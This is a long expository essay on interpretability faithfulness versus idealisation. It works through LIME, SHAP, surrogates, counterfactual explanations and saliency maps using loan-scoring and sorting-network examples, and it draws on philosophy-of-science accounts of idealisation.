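# Must Interpretability Explanations Be Faithful to the Network, or Only to an Idealised Target?

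## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and what an idealisation is

Interpretability research tries to work out what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Its explanations take many forms, such as a list of the words that swayed a decision, a diagram of the parts involved in a behaviour, a few lines of pseudocode, or a paragraph of English. All of these are simpler than the network. Some researchers hold that a good explanation must still describe the computation the network carries out. Others reply that scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false, the ideal gas law being the usual example, and see no reason why explanations of neural networks should meet a stricter standard. Much of the disagreement depends on what "faithful" and "idealised" mean, and people use both words in more than one sense.

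### What a neural network computes

A neural network takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list x into σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds some added constants and σ is the nonlinear function. The last layer produces the output, and the numbers between input and output are called activations. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, example after example, to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each one.

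A few weights can implement an operation that people have a name for, such as sorting two numbers. For any a and b, b + ReLU(a − b) is the larger number and a − ReLU(a − b) is the smaller. If a = 3 and b = 1, ReLU gives 2, and the outputs are 3 and 1. If a = 1 and b = 3, ReLU gives 0, and the outputs are again 3 and 1. Someone reading the weights, however, would see only a few ones and minus ones.

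Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), every part reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Researchers can therefore remove one part's contribution and see how the model's output changes. This is an ablation, the simplest kind of intervention on a network. If a small set of connected parts produces some behaviour, researchers call that set a circuit.

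A researcher with access to a network can read every weight, rerun any input and change any activation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this researcher to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body but does not necessarily understand the body as a whole. Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a language model could in principle be written as a single giant function, but that the formula would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher quoted in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), likens the parameters to a binary computer program, which a person can hardly read even though a machine can run it.

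*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that a network's neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond to meaningful roles. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for features instead, which are directions in activation space that they take to each represent one property of the input.

### An explanation as a model of a model

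A network that predicts illness from medical records is a model of something in the world, and an explanation of the network is a model of that model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this as a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the phenomenon, h* is the network that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the network. Following the philosopher Will Fleisher, they call the second link "model-of-model".

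The network is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the network. Oh and Jin argue that fully meeting both conditions would not show that the network works the way the phenomenon does. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. An explanation that names the mark is entirely faithful but teaches a doctor nothing about pneumonia. On their view, even the most detailed account of a network's internals has the same limit, because the added detail is only about the network.

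### Same output, different steps

Faithfulness is also different from plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction, on which an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can easily be one without the other. But "the model's reasoning" is ambiguous, in a way that sorting algorithms illustrate well.

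*On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) describes how to build a network that sorts lists exactly, by arranging comparisons of two numbers in the pattern of the bitonic sort algorithm. A network based on bubble sort would also work but would need more layers. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, both networks would output 1, 2, 3, 4.

- Bubble sort compares only neighbours, from left to right, and swaps any pair in the wrong order. After one pass the list is 1, 3, 2, 4. One swap in the second pass finishes the job.
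- Bitonic sort first puts the left half in rising order and the right half in falling order, which gives 1, 3, 4, 2. It then compares items two places apart (first with third, second with fourth), which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A last round of comparisons between neighbours gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the two networks apart using any list of numbers, however long. "Large numbers bubble up to the end" is therefore a behaviourally faithful explanation of both networks, because it gives the right output every time. But it is mechanistically faithful only to the bubble-sort network, because it matches only that network's steps. The intermediate steps differ, since bubble sort never passes through 1, 2, 4, 3 on this input. If the comparison between the first and third positions fails in the bitonic network, an engineer who believes the bubble-sort explanation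 will not know that there is such a comparison to repair.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as faithful to a model M over a range of inputs D to the extent that, at each layer i, the intermediate values sᵢ that follow from E closely match the activations xᵢ in M. They call this explanatory faithfulness, though "mechanistic faithfulness" is a plainer name. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same distinction between this and behavioural faithfulness, and adds that post-hoc methods, which explain a finished network from outside, typically aim only for the behavioural kind.

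Researchers use "faithful" in different ways, though. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and by that test the bubble-sort explanation of a bitonic network does very well. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and colleagues let the choice of measure depend on the intended use. For safety, an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs but can be less faithful on others. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the choice matters, because any two of the three existing criteria it compares rank explanations differently.

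Another, independent distinction is between functional explanations, which give the purpose of a part, and mechanistic explanations, which describe how the part does its work. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, "the heart exists to pump blood" is functional, while an account of its chambers, valves and muscles is mechanistic. Explanations in interpretability tend to mix the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding the function of a network's different components, each of which carries out a step of some algorithm. A diagram of these components explains the network mechanistically, because it shows the order of the steps, but it may explain each component only functionally, for example by labelling a head "finds the repeated name" without showing how the head finds it.

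Mechanistic work still relies on behavioural evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* calls the contrast between "inner" and behavioural approaches misleading, since researchers usually learn what a component does by changing it and watching the output.

### Abstraction and idealisation

Any explanation shorter than the network omits something. Leaving something out doesn't make an explanation false, and philosophers of science call it abstraction. King (2025), in the draft *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, distinguishes abstraction, which removes a truth, from idealisation, which assumes a falsehood. To explain why a pendulum takes one second to swing, a physicist can leave out its colour, which is an abstraction. Treating the string as weightless is an idealisation, because every string weighs something. King admits that separating the two neatly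 is itself an idealisation.

The London Underground map abstracts by leaving out the depth of the tunnels, and it idealises by drawing winding tunnels as straight lines, an example that Sullivan (2024) uses in *SIDEs* to introduce idealisation to computer scientists. An explanation of a network can do both. If it says "these five components matter for this behaviour" and leaves out the rest, it is an abstraction, provided the statement is true. If it replaces a curved function with a straight line, it is an idealisation.

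The ideal gas law is the standard example of an idealisation that works. It reads PV = nRT: pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times the temperature. The derivation assumes particles that exert no forces on one another. Real particles do attract and repel each other, but only over very short distances, and in a thin gas they spend nearly all their time far apart. Physicists can check how much the false assumption costs. Statistical mechanics also yields a more accurate equation, the virial equation, which puts the interactions back in:

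PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

Here n/V is the density of the gas, and B and C depend on its temperature and on the forces between its particles. At low density the terms after the 1 are close to zero, which leaves the ideal gas law. Suppose the first correction is 0.4 per cent, and someone compresses the gas to a hundred times its density at the same temperature. That correction grows to 40 per cent, and the next term grows ten-thousandfold. The ideal gas law then gives the wrong pressure and a misleading explanation of it, because the forces it leaves out now help determine the pressure. At high pressure physicists use other equations, such as van der Waals's.

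This kind of check is called de-idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026) find that physicists do it in at least three ways: within a single model, by comparing models, and by measurement.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. Dutch authorities use a program called AERIUS Calculator to estimate how much nitrogen a planned project will deposit on protected nature areas. The calculation stopped 5 kilometres from the road for traffic, but followed nitrogen from farms much further. Sullivan says the cut-off was made to save computing power, and reports that it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the minister responsible told parliament that the reason was different, because nobody can meaningfully trace a deposit to a particular road project from more than a few kilometres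 away. The minister acknowledged that nitrogen can travel hundreds of kilometres, but added that each hectare beyond the 5-kilometre line receives only a fraction of what a hectare inside it does.

That last point is a fair defence if the question is what one road does to one hectare of heath, but a poor one if the question is how much roads and farms each contribute in total. The ring between 5 and 25 kilometres from a single source has 24 times the area of the circle inside it, so a deposit one twenty-fourth as heavy per hectare adds up to the same total. The cut-off left out the deposit in that ring for roads but included it for farms.

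In January 2021, as the law firm VBK recounts, the Council of State held that the government had not given adequate reasons for the 5-kilometre cut-off, even for single projects. The government then moved to 25 kilometres, which took effect in the calculator on 20 January 2022, according to a Council of State ruling of April 2023. In that ruling the court accepted the new limit because the minister could now point to reports from two Dutch research institutes and an expert opinion. Nitrogen also travels further than 25 kilometres, so the court accepted a false boundary once the minister had shown good grounds for drawing it there.

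### When a distortion is harmless

The philosopher Michael Strevens has an influential account of why the gas law is an acceptable idealisation. He proposes starting from the full causal story behind an event and removing every element you can while the event still follows from the rest. The elements that remain are the difference-makers, and a good idealisation distorts only the elements that were removed. On this view the false assumption is also useful, because by setting the forces between particles to zero, physicists signal that those forces do not matter here, which a more accurate equation would obscure. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, reports that philosophers reason in the same way about evolutionary models that are right about natural selection but wrong about, for example, random drift or migration.

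We can judge an idealisation only once we know what question the explanation should answer and how precise the answer needs to be. *Idealisations in Economics*, a blog essay that draws on Strevens, points out that a factor can affect the exact value of a quantity without affecting its approximate value. For example, forces between particles help determine a gas's pressure to the sixth decimal place, but they make no difference to whether the pressure roughly doubles when the volume halves.

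Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, calls Strevens's kind of idealisation minimalist and distinguishes it from two others. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify to make a problem tractable and expect to restore the detail as their methods improve. In multiple-models idealisation, they keep several models that contradict one another and use each for the purposes it suits. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, stress that each type needs its own justification. Someone who defends a simplified account of a network by pointing to the gas law is relying on the minimalist justification, and so needs some evidence that the distorted parts make no difference.

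The phrase "idealised target" is also ambiguous. One can read the gas law as a distorted description of the gas in a particular tank. Jones's *Don't Blame the Idealizations* instead reads it as exactly true of a different gas, made of point masses that never interact, which physicists then use as a model of the gas in the tank. Both readings give the same predictions. On the first, some statements in the description are false, and a critic should ask which ones and whether they concern a difference-maker. On the second, the description is true, and the only possible error is in the further claim that the two gases are alike in the respect that matters.

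The second reading fits much interpretability work. Researchers often train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network, and then take their explanation from the surrogate. Even if they describe the surrogate correctly in every detail, they have established nothing about the network until they show in what respects the two agree.

### Three standards for a good explanation

The strict standard requires mechanistic faithfulness, so an explanation fails if its steps are not the network's steps, however well it predicts. The underlying definition comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" is similar in spirit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends partly on its user's goal, and that one can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. The strict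 standard allows an explanation to leave out details and round values, but not to substitute a different algorithm for the network's.

Fleisher and Sullivan use the gas law as their model, which leads to the question-relative standard. By this standard, an explanation is good if it is right about the difference-makers for a stated question, whatever else it distorts. How demanding the standard is depends on the question. The bubble-sort explanation is good enough if the question is whether the bitonic network will sort 3, 1, 4, 2 correctly. But if the question is what happens when the comparison between the first and third positions fails, only an account of the real steps can answer it, and the two standards require the same thing.

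On the usefulness standard, an explanation is good if it helps someone carry out a task, such as finding a fault or predicting a failure, whether or not it describes the network. A wrong diagram that helps an engineer find a faulty part would meet this standard. Philosophers disagree about whether a false but useful explanation gives any understanding. Of the research orientations that Barez and colleagues survey, the "pragmatic" one, which uses proxy tasks to work towards safety interventions, is closest to the usefulness standard. The "ambitious" one, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, is closer to the strict standard.

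## Simple stand-in models for single decisions

A bank's neural network rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know why. The usual method runs the network on many altered versions of the application, fits a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results, and takes the reasons from the surrogate. It does not examine the network's internal workings. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME's surrogate is usually linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs, and it only has to approximate the network on applications similar to the one it explains.

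### How LIME builds its stand-in

Suppose the network receives two numbers, x1 for income and x2 for savings, scaled so that a typical applicant has 1 for each. Training has left it computing x1·x2, and the bank approves any score of 1 or more. Nobody at the bank knows this formula. Take an approved applicant at (1, 2), with a typical income, twice the typical savings and a score of 2. LIME explains the decision in four steps:

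1. Perturb: make altered copies of the application, such as (0.9, 1.9), (0.9, 2.1), (1.1, 1.9) and (1.1, 2.1).
2. Query: run the network on each copy. The scores are 1.71, 1.89, 2.09 and 2.31.
3. Weight by closeness: give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. If σ is 0.5, each of these four copies gets a weight of 0.92. A copy at (1.6, 0.5) would get about 0.00003, so it would hardly count.
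4. Fit: find the linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error. Raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 lifts the average score from 1.8 to 2.2, so x1 gets a coefficient of 2. Raising x2 from 1.9 to 2.1 lifts it from 1.9 to 2.1, so x2 gets a coefficient of 1. The formula must also give 2 at (1, 2), which makes it 2·x1 + x2 − 2.

In general, LIME picks the stand-in g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the network, π holds the weights, L is the weighted error, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. To explain decisions about text or images, LIME deletes words or greys out patches instead of slightly changing numbers, and Ω caps how many words or patches the explanation can use.

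The stand-in is very accurate near (1, 2) and badly wrong further away:

| Application | Network's score | Stand-in's score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2, approve | 2, approve |
| (1.1, 2.1) | 2.31, approve | 2.3, approve |
| (1.6, 0.5) | 0.8, refuse | 1.7, approve |

The network's score minus the stand-in's is (x1 − 1)(x2 − 2). The difference is small when both numbers are close to their original values, but at (1.6, 0.5) it is 0.6 × (−1.5), or −0.9.

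LIME fits a new formula for each decision, so a bank would be misusing the method if it used this stand-in to explain the refusal at (1.6, 0.5). The formula for the refused applicant, 0.5·x1 + 1.6·x2 − 0.8, gives the correct score of 0.8. It makes savings about three times as important as income, whereas income was twice as important as savings for the approved applicant. Each formula is accurate near its own applicant, but neither shows that they differ because the network multiplies income by savings.

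Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits the perturbed copies and showing the user the result.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a score among the inputs instead. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, records how the prediction changes, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose income and savings vary independently and each average 1, so the starting score is 1. If the refused applicant's income comes first, it raises the score by 0.6 to 1.6, and savings then lower it by 0.8. If savings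 come first, they lower the score by 0.5, and income then raises it by 0.3. On average, income contributes +0.45 and savings −0.65, which together take the score from 1 to 0.8.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of sharing out the score has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input never loses credit when its effect grows. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties. But the theorem doesn't determine which starting point to use. If the bank compares the refused applicant with someone at (2, 1) instead of the average applicant, income contributes −0.3 and savings −0.9, so income changes from a point in the applicant's favour to a reason for the refusal.

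Lenders in the United States send refused applicants an "adverse action notice" that lists the reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines one US bank's proposal to pick these reasons by their average contribution under a variant of SHAP. Any such procedure depends on a particular view of what makes a reason faithful, and the paper argues that a bank should state that view and defend it for the setting at hand.

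### Rudin's argument that such explanations must be wrong

The best-known attack on these methods is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. The imaginary bank, for example, could replace its network with the formula x1·x2 as soon as someone discovered it. Any less faithful explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, so Rudin concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the network.

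The argument works well against a stand-in offered as a copy of the whole network, but less well against LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that complete faithfulness is usually impossible, and claim only that the stand-in matches the network near one input. An abstraction can also be true of the network. For example, it can be true that a small rise in savings would have helped this applicant about three times as much as the same rise in income.

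Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on completely different inputs. I think this argument is stronger because it applies even if the surrogate's predictions are perfect. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce scores that a linear model containing race predicts fairly well. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

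Someone with access to the program could settle the matter by changing the race recorded for a defendant, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the score changed. LIME runs this kind of test on the inputs it perturbs, but fitting a surrogate only to recorded scores involves no such test.

Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place. For predicting re-arrest, a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

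The dispute continues. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, repeat Rudin's argument and conclude that a surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. "Unknown" is too strong as a general claim, because researchers can test a method on models they already understand. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any one decision, and it found more than 90 per cent of those features on average. These classifiers were simple, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well LIME works on a large network.

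### Fleisher's reply and Sullivan's objection

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts Rudin's premises that LIME's formula works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers, but he does not accept the conclusion. The gas law differs from real gases in the same ways, and people still learn something about gases from it. Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions bring the benefits that idealisations bring in science. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They show which inputs are unimportant by setting their weights to exactly zero. They also direct attention to one pattern among many, the effect of small changes, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

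Sullivan objects that this shows only what LIME is meant to do. An explanation can set an input's weight to zero even though that input decided the case, and the applicant can't tell this zero from one given to an input that didn't matter. LIME's idealisations therefore need to be tested, and Sullivan proposes a framework called SIDEs for doing so. An explanation has to pass each of the framework's four stages and keep them consistent with one another.

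The first stage is to specify the explanation's purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, but trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while a bank's auditor may trust a model only after seeing the reasons for its decisions. The second stage covers the idealisation practice, meaning the type of idealisation and its justification. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that LIME and SHAP follow Strevens's minimalist approach, which allows distortion only of factors that make no difference. The third stage turns the ideals behind that practice into rules that researchers can test. The fourth concerns what users see. Physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false, but a loan applicant who reads "insufficient savings" doesn't know that this explanation comes from a linear approximation.

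Sullivan offers three candidate rules for the third stage:

- "Map" requires the surrogate and the network to give the same output for every input. The stand-in fitted at (1, 2) fails, because it approves the applicant at (1.6, 0.5).
- "Elimination" requires that removing any of the inputs the explanation treats as irrelevant, alone or together, leaves the network's decision unchanged.
- "Prob" relaxes either rule, so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold.

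Removing inputs only one at a time can miss those that matter in combination. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. Removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes one input at a time would treat both as irrelevant, even though removing both could reverse the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments, where a method that removed features one by one did much worse than LIME on decision trees. It is also hard to decide what removing an input means. An application can't lack an income, so the tester has to put in some other value, and the result may depend on which.

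On the map rule, Sullivan cites an experiment from *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced MUSE, a method that describes how a model behaves in different regions of its inputs. In Sullivan's account, the best method in the comparison approached 85 per cent agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan thinks even 80 per cent is probably too low for a claim about what caused a decision. A lower threshold might suit an engineer looking for bugs, but an applicant who has been refused wants to know the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

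Map is a harsh test for LIME, however, since LIME isn't meant to match the network everywhere. Elimination is fairer because it applies to one decision at a time. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it, but researchers now use similar tests. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, measures "sufficiency", which is whether the words that an explanation ranks highest are enough to reproduce the prediction. Elimination is more demanding because it covers every combination of the discarded words.

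Recent results also vary widely between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on many models and found faithfulness violations of 6 per cent for both methods on Californian house prices, but 26 per cent for SHAP and 20 per cent for LIME on ratings of wine quality. These figures don't measure the same thing as the 85 per cent from 2019, so they can't show whether the methods have improved. They suggest that a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. People can also build models that make LIME and SHAP return misleading explanations, and *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) describes both methods as popular but fragile.

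Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort some factors that do make a difference, and so fail as minimalist idealisations. One remedy is multiple-models idealisation, which would combine explanations that have different weaknesses, as chemists do with incompatible models of the chemical bond. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once may confuse an ordinary user. Sullivan therefore expects this remedy to work better for engineers who audit models than for people who receive decisions.

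### Explanations that name a change

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For the applicant at (1.6, 0.5), one such explanation is "if the applicant's savings had been 0.625, the bank would have approved the loan". This is true because 1.6 × 0.625 = 1. Supporters of the method point out that such statements can't be false, since they come from running the network itself.

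Sullivan replies that the idealisation lies in selecting which change to report. Raising income to 2 would also have worked, so reporting only the savings implies that savings are what matters. Sullivan's main concern is that helping people understand a decision can conflict with the other purpose of these explanations, recourse, which means telling applicants what they can do to get a different result. If the largest factor in a refusal was the applicant's age or race, an explanation meant for understanding has to mention it, but advice on recourse can't, because applicants can't change it. An applicant who mistakes this advice for the reason they were refused will miss the discrimination.

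Recourse depends on how the world works as well as on the network. Suppose the refused applicant takes a better job that raises x1 to 2, but has to spend savings on moving house, which lowers x2 to 0.4. The score is 0.8 again, so the bank refuses again. The explanation was right about the network, but it assumed that income could change while savings stayed the same. Good advice needs a model of how one change causes others, and Sullivan notes that most work on recourse doesn't attempt one. Sullivan therefore counts most recourse methods as failed idealisations, though methods that work with uncertain causal knowledge might succeed. Sullivan accepts leaving out the network's main reason if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not an explanation.

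### Surrogates for a whole network

A researcher can fit one simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the network's behaviour as a whole instead of fitting a new formula for each decision. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares these surrogates to toy models in science, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. The comparison is imperfect because a surrogate describes another model, while a toy model in science describes the same thing in the world as its full-scale counterpart.

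Páez denies that these surrogates are idealisations of the usual kinds. They aren't Galilean, because nobody plans to restore the missing detail later, and restoring it all would bring back the network that nobody could understand. Nor are they minimalist. A minimalist idealisation has to identify the factors that really made the difference, but researchers can usually find many surrogates that are about equally accurate and rely on different inputs (the Rashomon effect). Páez concludes that surrogates are valuable for what they allow people to do, such as predict how the system will respond to a change.

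The Rashomon effect doesn't quite support this conclusion. It shows that agreement with the network's outputs can't single out one surrogate, which is a problem of identifiability. But there is still a fact about which inputs the network responds to, and testers can look for it by changing one input while holding the others fixed. Two trees that agree on every recorded applicant may disagree about an applicant with high income and no savings, and running the network on that case would show which tree is wrong.

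Páez is more persuasive on the limits of local explanations. The approved and refused applicants get formulas that rank income and savings in opposite orders. Someone who sees only those formulas can't predict the outcome for a third applicant, but someone who knows roughly how the whole system behaves can. In one study Páez describes, people correctly answered more questions about which groups of patients had a high risk of diabetes when they used a decision tree taken from a larger model than when they used a list of rules.

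Some of Páez's other examples support Rudin. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers built it from 165,000 cases, using only age and previous failures to appear in court, and it did as well as a complex model with 64 inputs. A court with such a checklist has little reason to keep the complex model and use the checklist to explain it.

A surrogate that closely matches its network can still predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear formula fitted directly to the costs 0.78.

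As expected, the surrogate did worse than the directly fitted formula, because fitting to the costs selects the linear formula closest to them. Most of the network's behaviour was linear, but the size of the gap shows that the nonlinear remainder, which the surrogate left out, included much of what made the network better than a simple formula.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices from only those areas in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest tenth, at roughly 0.65. But it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the richest areas, so the degree of match did not show which model predicted prices more accurately. None of this counts against the surrogate as an account of the network, because such an account should also reproduce the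 network's mistakes.

### Judging the loan explanation

By the strict standard, LIME's explanation of the refusal fails, because the stand-in adds income and savings, whereas the network multiplies them. More queries could not fix this, just as they could not tell the two sorting networks apart. A network that computed ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4, which always equals x1·x2, would get the same stand-in. However, inspecting the network's internals would not change any of the test results above, because those tests all measure how outputs respond to inputs.

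The stand-in model does better under the question-relative standard, but only for a narrow question. If the applicant asks which small change would have raised the score most, 0.5·x1 + 1.6·x2 − 0.8 gives the right answer, even though its form is wrong. It would poorly explain how the bank treats applicants in general, or what would happen if income and savings both changed a lot. In a real case, where nobody knows the formula, the bank would first have to check the fit near the applicant and confirm that the omitted inputs made no difference. If a letter only lists "savings" as the reason, the applicant can't tell which of these questions that answers.

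LIME does best when judged by usefulness, at least when the user is looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning used LIME to pick out irrelevant words that a text classifier was using, and removing those words made the classifier more accurate on new web pages.

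In both experiments, people could recognise the fault as soon as they saw it. They knew, for example, that snow has nothing to do with being a wolf. A refused applicant cannot check an explanation this way, because "insufficient savings" sounds reasonable whether or not it was the reason. There is also less evidence about whether explanations help people in that position. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36 of the papers had tested them on users.

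## Saliency maps and feature visualisations

LIME only needs to query a network, but two other kinds of explanation, both in the form of pictures, also use the network's weights. A saliency map starts from one image that the network has classified and marks the pixels that mattered for the output. A feature visualisation needs no particular image. A computer generates an input that makes one unit inside the network respond as strongly as possible, so that people can see what the unit responds to.

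### The gradient and integrated gradients

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of S(x), the network's score for a class, with respect to the input image x. The gradient has one entry for each pixel xⱼ, the derivative ∂S/∂xⱼ, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. One backward pass computes all the entries, and the map shows the pixels whose entries are largest in magnitude most brightly.

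In the imaginary bank's network, the inputs are income x1 and savings x2 instead of pixels. The score is x1·x2, so the slope for income is x2 and the slope for savings is x1. For the refused applicant at (1.6, 0.5), the gradient is (0.5, 1.6), the same numbers as the coefficients in LIME's formula for that applicant. Strictly speaking, the gradient describes a linearised network, whose slopes are the same everywhere. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, so the linearised network matches it exactly on the piece that contains the input. But the saliency map doesn't show how far that piece extends.

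An input can also matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although without x the score would be 0 too. Integrated gradients gets around this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline b, such as an all-black image, to the input:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

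Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole score.

For the refused applicant, with a baseline of (0, 0), the average slope for income is 0.25, so income gets 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4. The average slope for savings is 0.8, so savings get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the two add up to the score of 0.8. If the baseline is the average applicant, the attributions are the same as under SHAP, positive for income and negative for savings. Depending on the method and the baseline, then, the attribution for savings is three times that for income, equal to it, or has the opposite sign. None of these results is a mistake. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while integrated gradients divides up the difference in score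 between this applicant and another one.

Both methods use the weights to calculate gradients, but the gradients depend only on how the output varies with the input. The bubble-sort and bitonic networks compute the same function, so their maps would be identical. In that sense, these maps are behavioural explanations.

### The random-network test

By 2018 researchers had many variants that produced clearer pictures. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the two methods' outputs together. People often judged these methods by how their maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is risky, because the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge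 detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines objects without a neural network.

They then proposed the random-network test, now known as a sanity check. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that explains what a trained network has learned should give a different result on a random one. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input. After each step, they recomputed the maps for the same images and measured how closely the new maps resembled the originals. They also ran the test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing.

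| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Pass |
| GradCAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs scramble | Depends on the measure |

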